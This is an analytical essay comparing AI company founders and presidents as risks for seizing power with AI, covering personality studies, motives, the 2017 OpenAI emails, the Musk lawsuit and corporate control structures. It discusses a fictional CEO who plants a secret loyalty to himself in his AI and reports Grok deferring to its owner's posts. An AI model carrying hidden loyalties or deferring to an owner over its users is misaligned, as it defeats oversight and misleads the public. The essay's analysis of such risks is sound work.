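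Politicians describe themselves more mildly. In the German research that Smith and colleagues describe, 1,632 candidates for state parliaments reported moderate levels of dark traits, with higher scores among younger, more right-wing and more ideologically extreme candidates. Nai and Toros mention a Danish study in which politicians scored higher than voters on honesty and humility. But a manipulative person has good reason to lie on such a questionnaire. The safest conclusion seems to be that people with a wide range of personalities win elections. In Review of Democracy's *Some Like it Dark* (2024), Nai noted that his later data, from more than 100 elections, include politicians who score low on the Dark Triad.

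*Shall we serve the dark lords?* (Landay, Harms and Credé, 2019), a meta-analysis of 92 studies, found that people with psychopathic tendencies were slightly more likely to become leaders and slightly less effective in the role. The tendencies helped men become leaders, whereas women with them received lower ratings for effectiveness. Newspapers have reported that one chief executive in five is a psychopath, but Credé said there was no evidence that psychopaths fill every executive suite (Iowa State University, 2018).

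*Correlates of psychopathic personality traits in everyday life*, a survey of about 3,400 people, found a weak correlation of 0.13 between psychopathy and the number of leadership positions a person had held. This means the two have less than 2% of their variation in common. Boldness seems to account for most of the link, since the correlation was 0.15 for fearless dominance and only 0.05 for coldheartedness. Narcissism follows a similar pattern. *Narcissism and Leadership*, another meta-analysis, found that narcissists are likelier to become leaders but are no better at leading, and that extraversion can explain their advantage. People may be choosing leaders for being outgoing, and some outgoing people are narcissists.

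In a 2007 study, Chatterjee and Hambrick followed 111 chief executives of computer hardware and software companies. They estimated each one's narcissism from signs such as the prominence of his photograph in the annual report and how often he said "I" in interviews. The more narcissistic chief executives changed strategy more and made more and larger acquisitions. Their companies had bigger wins and bigger losses, but did no better or worse on average than the others.

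If narcissists gamble more, and a race eliminates the gamblers who lose, the few companies left at the front could have leaders who are more narcissistic than those in the industry as a whole, even though narcissism did not help the average company. Applying this to AI is a guess, because the companies in the study belonged to an earlier generation and nobody has published comparable scores for today's AI founders. An election to a single office might work similarly, since only one of the candidates who gambled on a presidential run gets the job.

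Except on the Swedish tests, where politicians and chief executives scored nearly the same, the two groups can't be compared fairly. Experts rated the politicians, members of the public answered questions about themselves, and Chatterjee and Hambrick looked at photographs and pronouns, so there are no narcissism scores for chief executives comparable to the candidates' scores. It would be hard to justify giving either presidents or founders a higher figure for willingness on this evidence.

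### What power does to the people who hold it

A decent person could rise to the top in politics or at a technology company and change afterwards. It is hard to tell from observing real leaders whether power corrupted them or corrupt people sought power. *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, 2015) avoided this problem by assigning power at random.

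In the first experiment, 162 Swiss business students acted as leaders, and everyone was paid according to the leaders' choices. A leader could keep the default split, give up a little so that the followers gained more, or take an extra 50 points while reducing the followers' total by 60. Some leaders had three followers instead of one. Some also had a fourth option, which gave the leader 150 extra points and reduced the followers' total by 180. The predicted chance that a leader would take extra points at the group's expense was 39% with one follower and three options. It was about 60% when the leader had either more followers or more options, and 78% with both.

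That is a large effect, but the more powerful leaders also had a fourth option, which paid three times as much as the ordinary selfish one. They had three followers to share the loss, so each follower lost only a third as much from the same choice. Some of these students may have had the same scruples as everyone else but been offered a larger payoff. If so, the experiment fits Forethought's suggestion that many powerful people are opportunists at least as well as it fits the idea that power changes character.

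The second experiment followed 168 leaders through repeated choices, and some gained power along the way. Before they played, the leaders learned that only 3% of participants had said a responsible leader should choose the selfish option. Corruption was highest among leaders who had both more power and high testosterone. Honest people behaved better at the start, but honesty didn't protect them from the effect of having power.

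Mead and colleagues (2018) suggested that narcissism might explain how power leads to corruption. They expected people who gained power to become more narcissistic, especially those with high testosterone, and thought a growing sense of entitlement was most likely to lead to corruption. *Testosterone increases narcissism and corruption among those with power, study suggests* (Dolan, 2018) reports that the research linked higher testosterone to entitlement and a willingness to exploit others.

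The leaders in Bendahan and colleagues' first experiment earned about $15 each for a quarter of an hour, so the result is weak evidence about presidents. But if power does make people less scrupulous, the effect should depend on how long someone has held it and how often other people tell him no. A founder who has run his own company since his twenties could then have lost more of his scruples than a president who spent decades bargaining with colleagues before taking office. A president who has governed for fifteen years among flatterers could have lost more than either. The experiments were too short to show which factor matters more.

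### Why averages settle so little

These researchers measured reasoning, composure, reputation, self-image and greed over small sums, but none measured willingness to seize a state. Any of these measures could fail to predict it. For example, a narcissist might leave office on time because he wants history to admire him, and a modest, conscientious official might help suspend an election because he sincerely believes he is saving the country.

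Even if studies measured willingness perfectly, they would describe averages over large groups, while the comparison here is between a handful of founders and one president. Suppose that willingness follows a bell curve and that only people at least three standard deviations above the average, about 1 in 740, would attempt a coup. If another group's average is 0.2 standard deviations higher, a gap as small as those in the Swedish tests, the figure becomes 1 in 390. If the averages are equal but the other group's spread is a fifth wider, so that it has more unusual people of every kind, the figure becomes 1 in 160. A difference in averages too small for most personality studies to detect could therefore nearly double the number of dangerous people, and a modest difference in spread could increase it even more.

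The number of people also matters. If each of five company leaders had an independent 10% chance of being willing to seek power through AI, the chance that at least one was willing would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, compared with 10% for a single president of the same character. But the five leaders may be alike, since similar investors chose them and they have been through the same race. The more alike they are, the closer the combined chance is to 10%.

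The founders leading the AI race are not a random sample of founders, just as a president is not a randomly chosen politician. These founders are few and have long public records. How one of them behaved the last time someone tried to overrule him is probably better evidence than the average score of any group he belongs to.

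## What reasons would each have to take more power?

Powerful jobs give the people in them reasons to want more power, whatever their character. A president who expects to be prosecuted after leaving office has a reason to stay that another president lacks, even if the two have the same personality. These reasons can also change quickly. Someone who wouldn't have considered seizing power last year could become willing to after an indictment or a rival's breakthrough.

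### An elected leader's reasons

Elected leaders can usually hold power only for a limited time, and many try to stay longer. In *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (2020), Versteeg and colleagues found that at least a third of presidents worldwide who reached the end of their permitted time since 2000 tried to stay. They generally amended the constitution, asked a court to reinterpret it, or put a loyal placeholder in the job, rather than defying the constitution outright. The study includes countries like Russia, so the rate is probably much lower in secure democracies.

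Leaving office can also be dangerous, mainly for leaders who are forced out. Archigos, a database that Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza introduced in 2009, records how national leaders since 1875 lost office and what happened to them over the following year. Leaders who lost power by force usually went into exile, went to prison or died. Most of those who left through an election or another regular process suffered none of these. On average, an elected leader who follows the rules has little to fear, and a failed coup would put him in far more danger than a lost election.

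But a year is too short to catch most prosecutions in democracies. Nicolas Sarkozy left the French presidency in 2012 and entered prison in 2025, and South Korea's Lee Myung-bak left office in 2013 and went to jail in 2018. The threat of prison discourages leaders from breaking the law, but it gives those who have already broken it a reason to stay in office. In *The Stakes of Losing Office, Term Limits and Democracy* (2010), Baturo found that presidents were more likely to overstay when they had more money or safety to lose by leaving. Holding office can protect them from prosecution. Federal prosecutors dropped both of their criminal cases against Donald Trump after he won the 2024 election, because the Justice Department doesn't prosecute sitting presidents.

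Company leaders have much less to fear from losing their jobs. Most would still be rich and free, and could start again. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, left its board in 2018 and started a competitor, xAI, in 2023. A chief executive who had already used AI illegally would be in the same position as the frightened president, but an honest one would not.

Some incumbents believe that their opponents would ruin the country, and it is hard to separate that belief from self-interest. In June 1975 an Indian court found Indira Gandhi guilty of electoral malpractice and voided her election to parliament. Thirteen days later her government declared a state of emergency, then jailed opponents and censored newspapers. Gandhi spoke of a conspiracy against India and of helping the poor. She may have meant it, but after the ruling she also had a simpler motive, which was to stay in office. Any fear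 of reprisals was reasonable too, since the new government had her arrested after she lost the 1977 election.

The most ordinary motive is wanting officials who follow orders. The political scientist Terry Moe argued in *The Politicized Presidency* (1985) that voters hold American presidents responsible for nearly everything the government does, but presidents control only part of it. Any president, good or bad, therefore has reason to bring decisions into the White House and appoint loyalists, and would be tempted by obedient AI for the same reason.

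### A company leader's reasons

Founders of AI companies often say that they want the technology to turn out well for humanity, and that someone worse will build it if they don't. In a May 2015 email included in the compilation *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Sam Altman told Musk that there was almost certainly no way to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They founded OpenAI, with others, that year. In a 2016 email quoted by Tom's Hardware, Musk said that DeepMind, Google's AI lab, was causing him "extreme mental stress" and complained of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

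This reasoning has no obvious stopping point, because if the careful group ought to be first, it also ought to have more money, more chips and perhaps more secrecy. In a July 2017 email that OpenAI (2024) later published, Ilya Sutskever, another OpenAI co-founder, listed what the organisation needed. One item was to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage". He wrote that with enough funding, they had a real chance of setting the conditions for the birth of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI better than humans at most things. Nine days later, Musk forwarded an article about China's AI plans and suggested that it might be another reason to change course.

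The same fear was still driving the companies in 2026. Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic, argued in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that if one company doesn't build powerful AI, others will do so nearly as fast. By September, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described executives and researchers who thought they couldn't safely slow down alone and wanted governments, rivals or outside institutions to impose restraint on everyone. More than 1,200 employees of frontier labs had already signed a petition asking Washington to create international tools for slowing development. Someone who wanted to rule the world would have little reason to ask for such restraints unless he expected them to bind his rivals more than him.

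Wealth seems a weak reason for a chief executive to attempt a coup. Amodei calculates that John D. Rockefeller's fortune, about 2% of American GDP, would equal $600 billion today, and says Musk already had roughly $700 billion. He expects AI to produce personal fortunes in the trillions. Someone that rich would gain little from the extra money a coup might bring, and could lose everything. Money could instead buy enough influence over government policy to make a coup unnecessary, which is the danger Amodei describes. He says Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, but doing so wouldn't affect their control of the company's AI while they still ran the company.

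### The "AGI dictatorship" email

In 2017 OpenAI was a nonprofit, and its founders had concluded that it would need billions of dollars. They spent that summer and autumn negotiating over a for-profit company. Musk wanted most of the shares and the chief executive's job. The talks failed, he left, and in 2024 he sued Altman and OpenAI for abandoning the nonprofit mission. The case made many of the founders' private messages public.

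The best known is an email that Sutskever sent to Musk, Altman and Greg Brockman, a fourth co-founder, on 20 September 2017, signed from Brockman and himself. They told Musk that the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had said that he didn't want to control it, but they thought the negotiation had shown how much absolute control mattered to him. They wrote that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship", and that it would be a bad idea to create a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose to.

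Tom's Hardware wrongly credits Musk with the warning that Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, could create an AGI dictatorship. Sutskever and Brockman wrote it in an email, describing a fear of Musk's that they shared. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* correctly attributes the email to both of them.

Musk had apparently reassured the other two that their ability to leave was their greatest power over him. They disagreed, because they thought the company would matter much more than any individual once it was on track to AGI. This is a good objection to relying on resignations to restrain a chief executive, and it came from the two people who would have had to resign. Musk replied within nine minutes that he had had enough and that discussions were over.

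His proposal was less extreme than "absolute control" suggests. A week earlier he had written that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". He wanted to appoint four directors alongside the other founders' three, giving him a majority at the start. The board would then grow to perhaps sixteen, leaving him with a quarter of the seats, the least he was comfortable with. OpenAI published the whole email, but in its commentary it quoted only the first half of the sentence about control.

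But Musk may not have been willing to bind himself. Altman testified in May 2026 that Musk had refused to sign a contract making his control temporary, as Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports. Altman also said that when Musk's co-founders asked what would happen to that control if he died, Musk suggested that it might pass to his children. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) adds that Musk said he needed full control because he had been burned by not having it before, and that he wanted $80 billion for a city on Mars. These accounts all come from Altman and OpenAI, whom Musk was suing and who had a strong motive to make him look power-hungry.

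In the same email, Sutskever and Brockman also wrote that they didn't understand why the title of chief executive was so important to Altman, and that his reasons kept changing. They asked whether AGI was really his main motivation and how it connected to his political goals. According to Fortune (2026), Altman said in court that he and the others had started OpenAI partly because they didn't think any one person should control AGI, however good that person's intentions.

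Money also influenced the negotiations, though less obviously. Sutskever and Brockman admitted that they hadn't challenged Musk over control sooner because they were thinking about their financial return and considered their shares good enough. In private notes from the same year, quoted in Fortune (2026), Brockman wrote, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Neither man appears to have wanted to rule anything, but the prospect of wealth nearly persuaded them to let Musk have the control that they later called dangerous. A chief executive seeking power might benefit greatly from colleagues who put off objecting for financial reasons.

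The trial ended without a decision on whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit mission. On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, a nine-person jury unanimously found that Musk had sued after the three-year limit had passed. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, explains that the verdict was advisory, but that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed with it and dismissed the claims. Musk said that he would appeal, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* (2026).

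These emails are better evidence of the founders' motives than anything they said on stage, because the founders were arguing with one another and probably not writing for the public. In 2017 they took the danger of one person controlling AGI seriously, and at least one of them wanted more control than the others thought safe. But their dispute was over legal ownership of a start-up, and nobody in the emails proposes seizing a government.

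Comparable papers from elected leaders are harder to find. The public can request an American president's records only five years after he leaves office, and he can keep some kinds closed for up to twelve. The Supreme Court had to order Richard Nixon to hand over the White House tapes that ended his presidency. If founders look more eager for power than presidents in the documents now available, that may be because one of the founders sued the others and the lawsuit made their private papers public.

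### What company leaders say in public

Company leaders often warn about their own power. On *60 Minutes* in November 2025, Amodei said he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making decisions about AI. When his interviewer asked who had elected him and Altman, Amodei replied, "No one. Honestly, no one." Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Says He's 'Deeply Uncomfortable' With Unelected Tech Elites Shaping AI* reproduces the exchange.

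In his January essay, Amodei ranks the organisations he fears could use AI to seize power. The Chinese Communist Party comes first, followed by democracies with advanced AI, then undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies last. He thinks companies have the expertise and computing power but lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, so much of what they would need to do would be illegal or at least very suspicious. But he writes that they could still use their products to brainwash enormous numbers of users, and that ordinary corporate governance probably can't restrain them.

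Amodei, as the head of an AI company, has an obvious interest in that order, although his reason for it is similar to Tom Davidson's reason for thinking that a company would need to act in secret. He is also ranking overall threat, not desire for power. His proposed remedies are more informative than his discomfort. He suggests that companies publicly commit not to stockpile military hardware, and not to let single individuals use large amounts of computing power without accountability. Outsiders could check whether a company had kept such a promise, and breaking it would have consequences for the company's leader.

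In an August 2026 interview, Altman gave a different warning. He worried that a handful of companies or people would control AI and that everyone else would lose their say (Wheatley, *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered in too few hands*, 2026). He thought fear of AI escaping human control could bring this about, because people who felt a need to protect the world might give up too much liberty for safety. Wheatley interpreted this as indirect criticism of Amodei, who wants stronger regulation. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that a month earlier, Mark Zuckerberg had presented Meta's plan for widely available "personal superintelligence" as a safeguard against control by a few companies and governments.

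Each man's remedy suits his company. Meta wanted American developers to release models that anyone could download, OpenAI's chief executive resisted heavier regulation, and Anthropic's reputation rests on safety. All three executives may be sincere, since people tend to build companies around what they believe. But an executive who only wanted to justify his business plan, or who secretly wanted to take over, would say the same things.

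In November 2026, AI company leaders disagreed publicly about handing authority to AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent AI. She also cited Amodei's past remarks about turning "life-critical" decisions over to AI, and his view that people should stay in charge in many cases even if they decide worse. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that nobody should be okay with a "handover" of society to AI, and Altman defended human agency.

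Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reported that he distinguished an AI that governs society from one that drives a car or designs a drug, and said that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. He accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" while they built much the same products. Castro noted that Amodei's position resembled Altman's. Axios stood by Mills's report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei hadn't addressed his previous remarks on the topic.

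Handing decisions to AI is different from handing them to the head of an AI company, but the two could become hard to tell apart if a government came to depend on an AI whose values the company still decided. A founder could then gain a great deal of power while sincerely believing that he had handed it to something wiser.

### Grok and its owner

In July 2025 Musk showed how easily an owner can change what an AI system tells the public. When Grok, xAI's chatbot, named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation, Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it. By the next day Grok was naming low birth rates, one of his favourite concerns. *How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image* (2025), a New York Times analysis, tested successive versions of the chatbot on a set of political questions. By 11 July its answers had moved to the right on more than half of the questions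 and to the left on about a third.

Users also found that Grok 4, which xAI released that week, searched for Musk's posts before giving opinions on subjects like the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. The programmer Simon Willison could find no instruction to do this. xAI said the model had no opinions of its own, so it looked up what the company or Musk might have said. The company then changed the model's instructions. If xAI's account is right, an AI system began deferring to its owner without anyone planning it.

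This is far from a secret loyalty, since users noticed within days, and newspaper owners have always been able to push their opinions on readers. Elected leaders also want a say in AI's opinions. The same month, Trump signed an order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which restricted the language models that federal agencies could buy. But in the Grok case, a company leader had the means to tilt an AI towards his own views and used them over something as small as an answer that annoyed him.

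### Taking power because the other side might

A president and a company leader might each try to take over mainly to stop the other. *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* describes a chief executive who expects the government to panic once it understands how capable his AI is. He fears it might nationalise his company, regulate it out of existence, or use the AI for its own political ends. He wants a good future for humanity, but he also likes being in control. Both motives lead him to have his AI give its successors a secret loyalty to him while he still can, and he puts off deciding whether to use it. The scenario compares what he fears to what happened to Robert Oppenheimer, who lost his security clearance after the American government no longer needed him and he had begun to oppose the spread of nuclear weapons.

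That chief executive is fictional, but his fear is plausible. Platformer reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei an ultimatum in person. A president could similarly fear a company whose AI was better than anything the state had. He might also worry that his political opponents would win the next election and use the government's AI against him.

Fear of this kind could move even someone who would rather nobody took over, as a simple model with invented numbers shows. Suppose a company leader gives a value of 1 to a country that nobody has seized and 0 to one that the president has seized. He gives only 0.6 to ruling it himself. If he holds back, and believes the president has a chance *q* of taking over, he can expect 1 − *q*. If he acts, he succeeds with chance *s*, and he considers failure as bad as a takeover by the president, so he can expect 0.6*s*. Acting looks better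 to him when

*q* > 1 − 0.6*s*

With a 50% chance of success, he would have to think a presidential takeover more than 70% likely to act. If better AI raised his chance of success to 90%, he would act if he thought a takeover more than 46% likely. The same arithmetic applies to a president who fears a company leader. Each man's precautions also raise the other's estimate of *q*. For example, the president sees a company restricting access to its best model and demands control of it, and the company leader takes the demand as proof that his fear was justified.

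The president can act openly, for instance by asking for emergency powers or trying to nationalise the company, so the same level of fear would probably lead him to gather more power sooner than a founder would.

Amodei wants democracies to have powerful AI so that they can resist autocracies. According to Mills, he has said that democracies may eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deploy them first. In his essay, he also warns that democratic governments could turn such weapons on their own people. He wants to limit how democracies use AI at home and to ensure that using a drone army requires the cooperation of more than a handful of people.

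Public promises do little to reassure either side, since a leader plotting to take power would make the same ones as an honest leader. Inspection could do more. If the company leader could confirm that the military's AI would refuse a president's illegal orders, and the government could confirm that the company's models had no hidden loyalties, each would have less reason to move against the other first.

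## Who can stop or remove each of them?

Inspections can reassure people only if someone can act on the findings. To stop a leader, someone must see what he is doing, have the authority to block it or dismiss him, and have enough time to act. Company leaders differ from one another in how easily they can be stopped at least as much as they differ from presidents. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in a single meeting in 2023, but nobody can dismiss Elon Musk from SpaceX without his agreement.

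### What voters punish

Only elected leaders have to face voters, and the prospect of an election can improve a politician's behaviour before anyone votes. Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan measured this effect in *Electoral Accountability and Corruption* (2011), using federal audits of Brazilian towns chosen by lottery. Brazilian mayors can serve only two terms in a row, so the study compared first-term mayors, who could run again, with second-term mayors, who couldn't. Across 476 municipalities, the mayors who could run again misappropriated 27% less money. The gap was wider where courts were less likely to punish corruption, so elections seem to matter most when other checks are weak.

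A term limit removes a leader on a known date, but it also removes his reason to please voters before then. An American president in his second term is in the same position as the second-term mayors. The incentive to please voters also depends on the politician expecting a fair election, and someone who plans to control the vote count has much less to fear from them.

Voters may also forgive a candidate who attacks democracy. In *Democracy in America?* (2020), Matthew Graham and Milan Svolik asked nearly 1,700 Americans to choose between pairs of invented candidates for a state legislature. The candidates varied in party, policies and background, and some had taken an undemocratic position, such as saying that a governor should ignore rulings by judges from the other party. Candidates who took such a position lost an average of 11.7% of their vote share. In the pairings that looked most like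 real elections, with the usual combinations of party and policy, they lost 3.5%. Only 13.1% of respondents would reject their own party's candidate over such a position if that meant voting for the other party.

American presidential races are often close enough for a 3.5% loss to decide them, so this is still a check, though a poor one against a popular leader. The experiment may overstate it, because respondents read a plain description of what each candidate had said. Voters would find it much harder to judge a president who weakens the courts through a series of disputed legal steps.

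In November 2026 American voters gave the Democrats both houses of Congress by wide margins. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. From January 2027, Donald Trump's opponents will run the committees that summon officials and chief executives, and he will need their votes for his budgets. A president can resist a subpoena by claiming executive privilege, but a company's chief executive can't, so the new majority may learn more about the companies than about the White House.

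Trump remains president, however. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Transformer, 2026) notes that new AI laws will still need his signature. The result also isn't good evidence that voters punish attacks on democracy, because the president's party nearly always loses House seats in a midterm, whatever he has done.

### Blocking a president is quicker than removing one

Between elections, Congress can remove a president only if a majority of the House impeaches him and two-thirds of the Senate convicts him. No president has ever been removed this way. In February 2021, less than six weeks after Trump's supporters stormed the Capitol, 57 senators voted to convict him, ten short of the two-thirds needed. Prime ministers are easier to remove because they need the continuing support of parliament and of their own party. Liz Truss, for example, lasted only 49 days as Britain's prime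 minister in 2022.

Blocking a leader's order can be much faster than removing the leader. When President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law in December 2024, legislators voted to lift it within about three hours. The Constitutional Court removed him four months later.

Judges can suspend an order within days, and they sometimes rule against the executive. In August 2026, a federal court found that the Pentagon had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*. But courts rely on officials to enforce their rulings, and American courts have less power over a president personally than they used to. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court gave presidents absolute immunity from prosecution for using their core constitutional powers, and at least presumptive immunity for other official acts. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that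 a president who organised a military coup to stay in power would now be immune. The majority accused the dissenters of fearmongering with extreme hypotheticals, but did not specifically reject the coup example.

Much therefore depends on the people who receive the orders. On 3 January 2021, Trump was considering making Jeffrey Clark acting attorney general. Clark would have used the Justice Department to support Trump's false claims of election fraud. The department's leaders told Trump that they would resign together and that many others would follow. He dropped the idea that evening. No election or court could have stopped him so quickly. The threat worked because Trump needed the department's staff and because everyone would have noticed them leaving.

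### The board that fired Altman

In 2023 OpenAI's structure made its chief executive, Sam Altman, about as easy to dismiss as the leader of any AI company has been. A nonprofit board controlled the business, investors had no vote on the board's members, and Altman had no supervoting shares to protect him. On 17 November four of the six directors, including Ilya Sutskever, fired him, saying he hadn't been "consistently candid" with them.

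Altman was back four days later. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) attributes his return to an employee revolt and huge pressure from investors. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever himself, had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, unless the board resigned. The threat was believable because Microsoft had offered to hire them all. Most of the directors who had voted to fire Altman lost their seats.

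In 2017 Sutskever and Greg Brockman told Musk that their freedom to quit wouldn't restrain whoever controlled a company on track to AGI. Six years later, employees who threatened to quit got a decision reversed within days, but they were defending the chief executive, Altman, whom the board had fired. Many of them trusted him and thought the directors had explained themselves badly. They also had money at stake, because the crisis put in doubt a planned sale of employee shares that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion.

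This episode supports only limited conclusions. Stokel-Walker notes that an independent review attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety. Nobody had accused Altman of plotting anything, and employees might behave very differently if directors showed them proof that their chief executive was plotting something. But the directors would first have to find that proof, and Helen Toner, one of the four, said in 2024 that the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter.

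### Who holds the votes

Directors can usually fire a chief executive, but shareholders elect the directors, so a leader with most of the votes can replace a board that turns against him. Supervoting shares, which carry extra votes, let a founder keep that power while owning a minority of the company. Share structures with more than one class are becoming more common. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that 41% of American companies that first sold shares to the public in 2025 had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades.

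Musk's control is the most complete. SpaceX absorbed xAI in February 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Each Class B share has ten votes, and Class B holders elect a majority of the board. SpaceX's *S-1/A#2*, a later version of that filing, put Musk's share of all votes after the IPO at about 82.4%. Only Class B holders can remove him as chief executive or chairman. He controls those votes, so he can be removed only if he votes against himself, as a group of investors complained in a letter described by Fortune (2026).

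The Council of Institutional Investors (CII), in a letter to SpaceX, objected that Musk's extra votes have no expiry date. CII (2026) wants companies with unequal voting rights to return to one vote per share within seven years, unless each class of shareholders agrees to an extension. Jeffrey Sonnenfeld and Tian (2026), in *SpaceX's supervoting shares put a decades-old governance debate back in play*, defend extra votes, arguing that a dominant owner prevents a hired manager with no stake in the company from running it as a private fiefdom. This is a reasonable answer to investors who worry about waste, but it doesn't address concerns about what the dominant owner might do with the AI.

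Mark Zuckerberg held about 61% of the votes at Meta as of its 2025 proxy statement. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold slightly more than half the votes at Alphabet, Google's parent company. Sundar Pichai, its CEO, holds very few, so the two founders could have him removed whenever they chose.

OpenAI's nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the business but can appoint and remove every director of the company. Stokel-Walker describes the agreement with California's attorney general that established this power. The agreement also lets the foundation's safety committee halt the release of a model even if it meets the company's own safety thresholds. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board, but many of the foundation's other directors also sit on the company's. Altman, or someone he designates, first decides whether a model is safe to release.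 It is also unclear how much the power to halt releases would constrain a chief executive who kept his best model inside the company.

Anthropic divides control between its founders and a trust. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven co-founders gets one special share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters. Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live* that any four of the seven can decide how to cast those votes, so Dario Amodei needs three of the other six, who include his sister Daniela. Lichtenberg explains that if no majority of the founders agrees, the share's votes split the same way as the public shareholders' votes. The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

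The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, can appoint and remove four of the seven directors, so these votes don't decide who fills most of the board. Four directors should be enough to fire Amodei, but one of the trust's four seats was empty in October 2026, shortly before the IPO. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) pointed out that this left the trust with three of the six sitting directors, and complained that the agreement governing the trust wasn't public. The trust also gets advance notice of certain decisions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

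Other details also favour the founders. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that, according to the filing, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, so they have to act through the directors they choose. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic has also used an exemption from Nasdaq's rules to put Daniela Amodei on the committee that handles nominations and governance. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz concludes from a close reading of the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, a popular chief executive at Anthropic could survive an attempt to remove him much as Altman did, except that the company's rules would provide for it.

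| Leader | Who could dismiss him | His own influence over them |
|---|---|---|
| US president | Two-thirds of the Senate, after the House impeaches him | His party usually has more than a third of the Senate |
| British prime minister | The House of Commons, or his own party | Depends on his popularity with the party |
| Altman | OpenAI's board, which the foundation appoints | A seat on the board |
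| Pichai | Alphabet's board, which Page and Brin can replace | A seat on the board and very few votes |
| Amodei | Anthropic's board, with four of seven seats chosen by the trust | A seat on the board and one of seven voices in casting the founders' votes |
| Zuckerberg | Meta's board | About 61% of the votes that elect it |
| Musk | SpaceX's Class B shareholders | A majority of their votes |

Based on the table, "AI company leaders" seems like a poor category for this purpose. Altman and Pichai are easier to dismiss than a president, at least formally, while Musk and Zuckerberg are harder to dismiss than almost any elected leader and have no term limits. A founder who starts at 30 and keeps voting control could stay in charge for more than 40 years, compared with eight for a two-term president.

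### Employees and rivals

Employees are often better placed than directors to notice something wrong, and they can refuse to work on it, tell a journalist or leave. In 2018 about 4,000 people at Google signed a petition against Project Maven, which used the company's AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. Google let the contract lapse. In 2024 employees held sit-ins over Google's cloud contract with the Israeli government, and the company fired about 50 people. The number of objectors and Google's need for AI researchers whom its competitors would gladly hire may each explain part of the difference.

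Rivals can help restrain an AI company even though they have no authority over it. A researcher who resigns in protest can have a new job at a rival within a week, so he risks less by protesting. But rivals can inspect only the models a company makes public, and they won't learn about the others unless someone who has worked on them changes employers and talks.

Companies can penalise employees financially for speaking out. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and told them they could lose shares they had already earned if they refused. It stopped after journalists exposed the practice. Valuable shares can also keep people quiet without any threat, as they did for a time with Sutskever and Brockman in 2017.

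### What the new laws add

American states have begun to require more openness from AI developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. Developers must also send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. This partly addresses Forethought's April 2025 finding that companies had no duty to disclose what their internal models could do.

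New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to do so.

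The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed with Trump in September 2026, is voluntary. In December the White House said six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Reuters reported the deadline in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

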